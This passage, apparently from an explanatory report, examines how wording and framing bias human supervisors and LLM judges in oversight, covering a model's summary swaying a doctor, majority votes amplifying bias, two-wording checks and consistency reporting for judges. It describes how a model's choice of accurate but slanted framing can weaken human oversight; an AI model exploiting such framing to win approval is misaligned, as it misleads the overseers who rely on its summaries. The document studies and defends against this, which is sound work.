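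A summary can sway a supervisor even if every number in it is correct. Suppose a model recommends a new drug and a doctor checks the recommendation by reading the model's summary of the trial. The summary could report either survival or mortality rates, and doctors in the Geneva study rated a drug more highly when they read about mortality. Both versions would be accurate, but the doctor's decision would partly depend on which one the model chose. The doctor's agreement would therefore be weaker evidence for the recommendation than it seems.

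Telling the summarizer to preserve the original framing doesn't help much. In the earlier version of the study by Alessa and colleagues, such an instruction lowered the rate at which Llama 3 8B changed the sentiment from 21.9% to 21.0% for interviews but raised it from 14.5% to 15.2% for reviews. It is safer for supervisors to read the important parts of the source and record a provisional decision before they see the summary. When the evidence includes a rate, they should see it in both forms. This takes more time, so it makes most sense for serious cases and a random sample of the others.

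### Would nine reviewers solve the problem?

Adding reviewers can make a framing effect larger. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose each reviewer has a 60% chance of approving a case under one wording and a 40% chance under the other. The case goes through if a majority approves. With nine independent reviewers who all read the same wording, the chance of approval is

P = Σ C(9, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)⁹⁻ᵏ, summed from k = 5 to k = 9,

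where p is each reviewer's chance of approving and C(9, k) is the number of ways to choose k reviewers out of nine.

| Reviewers | Approval, first wording | Approval, second wording | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% | 20 points |
| 3 | 65% | 35% | 30 points |
| 9 | 73% | 27% | 47 points |
| 25 | 85% | 15% | 69 points |

A majority vote reduces random disagreement among reviewers, but here they all lean in the direction the wording suggests, so the vote amplifies that bias.

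The panel can avoid this by always showing the first wording to five reviewers and the second to four. The chance of approval is then about 53% whichever wording the case arrived in, provided someone can translate each case accurately into the other wording. But the panel's decisions are still close to random, and two such panels would disagree on about half of these cases.

Nine copies of one model are less independent than nine people with different training, experience and values, because the copies have the same parameters and tend to make the same mistakes. GPT-5-mini's repeated answers disagreed at a rate of only 0.8%, so eight extra copies would add almost no information. They wouldn't increase the framing gap much either, because the vote would nearly always match a single copy's verdict. A developer might mistakenly treat nine matching verdicts as nine independent pieces of evidence.

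Copies become more independent if the model is undecided about a case and samples its answers at random. The calculation above then applies, and a vote among copies that all read the same wording would increase the gap.

A panel of different models should work better. Weng and colleagues found that different judges mostly changed their verdicts on different cases. For any two judges, both changed their verdicts on fewer than a fifth of the cases where at least one did. But companies train their models on similar text, so the models on a mixed panel can still make the same errors.

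### Asking in both wordings

The simplest check is to ask each question in two opposite forms, accept the answer if the verdicts agree, and send the case to a person if they don't. The person should see the original material and both forms of the question, because framing affects people too.

Comparing a judge's verdicts under two wordings can reduce errors, but it leaves many in place. Suppose a judge assesses 10,000 cases, makes 800 errors under each wording and contradicts itself on 600 cases (invented numbers). Of the 1,600 total errors, 600 come from the contradictory cases, one each. The other 1,000 come from 500 cases where the judge was wrong both times, which the comparison can't detect because the verdicts agree. If people resolve every contradictory case correctly, the number of wrong decisions falls from 800 to 500.

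The cost is 10,000 extra model calls and 600 human reviews. At five minutes per review, the human work takes 50 hours.

Averaging two scores doesn't require human review, but the benefit may come from scoring twice rather than from changing the wording. Kim and colleagues found that averaging the ordinary and reversed scales improved accuracy in 17 of 21 comparisons with a single score. They then compared this mixed average with scoring twice on one scale, which requires the same number of scores. Across 20 settings, the mixed average was never clearly better than both two ordinary scores and two reversed ones. Averaging removes a bias completely only if the two wordings push the score equally far in opposite directions. It also hides disagreements that a developer could use to find cases that need attention.

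Developers should publish a judge's consistency alongside its accuracy. Weng and colleagues propose a "Judge Card" for this purpose, with a combined score from 0 to 1. The separate results are more useful than the combined score. That score depends partly on how many verdicts changed under equivalent rewording, but usually much more on what share of all the changes involved clear cases and equivalent policies. A judge that changed one verdict in 1,000 would score 0 if that verdict involved a clear case and an equivalent policy.

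A useful report would include:

- accuracy under each wording
- the rate of contradictory verdicts
- the rate of changed verdicts when the prompt stays the same
- the response to a real change in the standard

Developers need these figures for the policy they use and for each kind of case. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini's rate of changed verdicts ranged from 0% to 46% across ten questions, so an average can hide serious instability on some questions.

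The number of verdicts needed grows quickly as checks become more thorough. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) describes a design in which five models judge each item under three rubrics and two answer orders, for 30 verdicts per item. One rubric is deliberately stricter, so some disagreement between the verdicts is reasonable. A developer could run this test on a sample of cases and check the rest with two wordings.

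Asking the question in both wordings also misses any bias caused by the wording of the material under review. Hwang, Kim, Weng and their colleagues changed the question, the scale or the policy, but not that material. Their results don't show whether a judge would approve a program more readily after reading that it "passed 90 of 100 tests" than after reading that it "failed 10 of 100 tests". Developers can check this by rewriting the evidence as well as the question.
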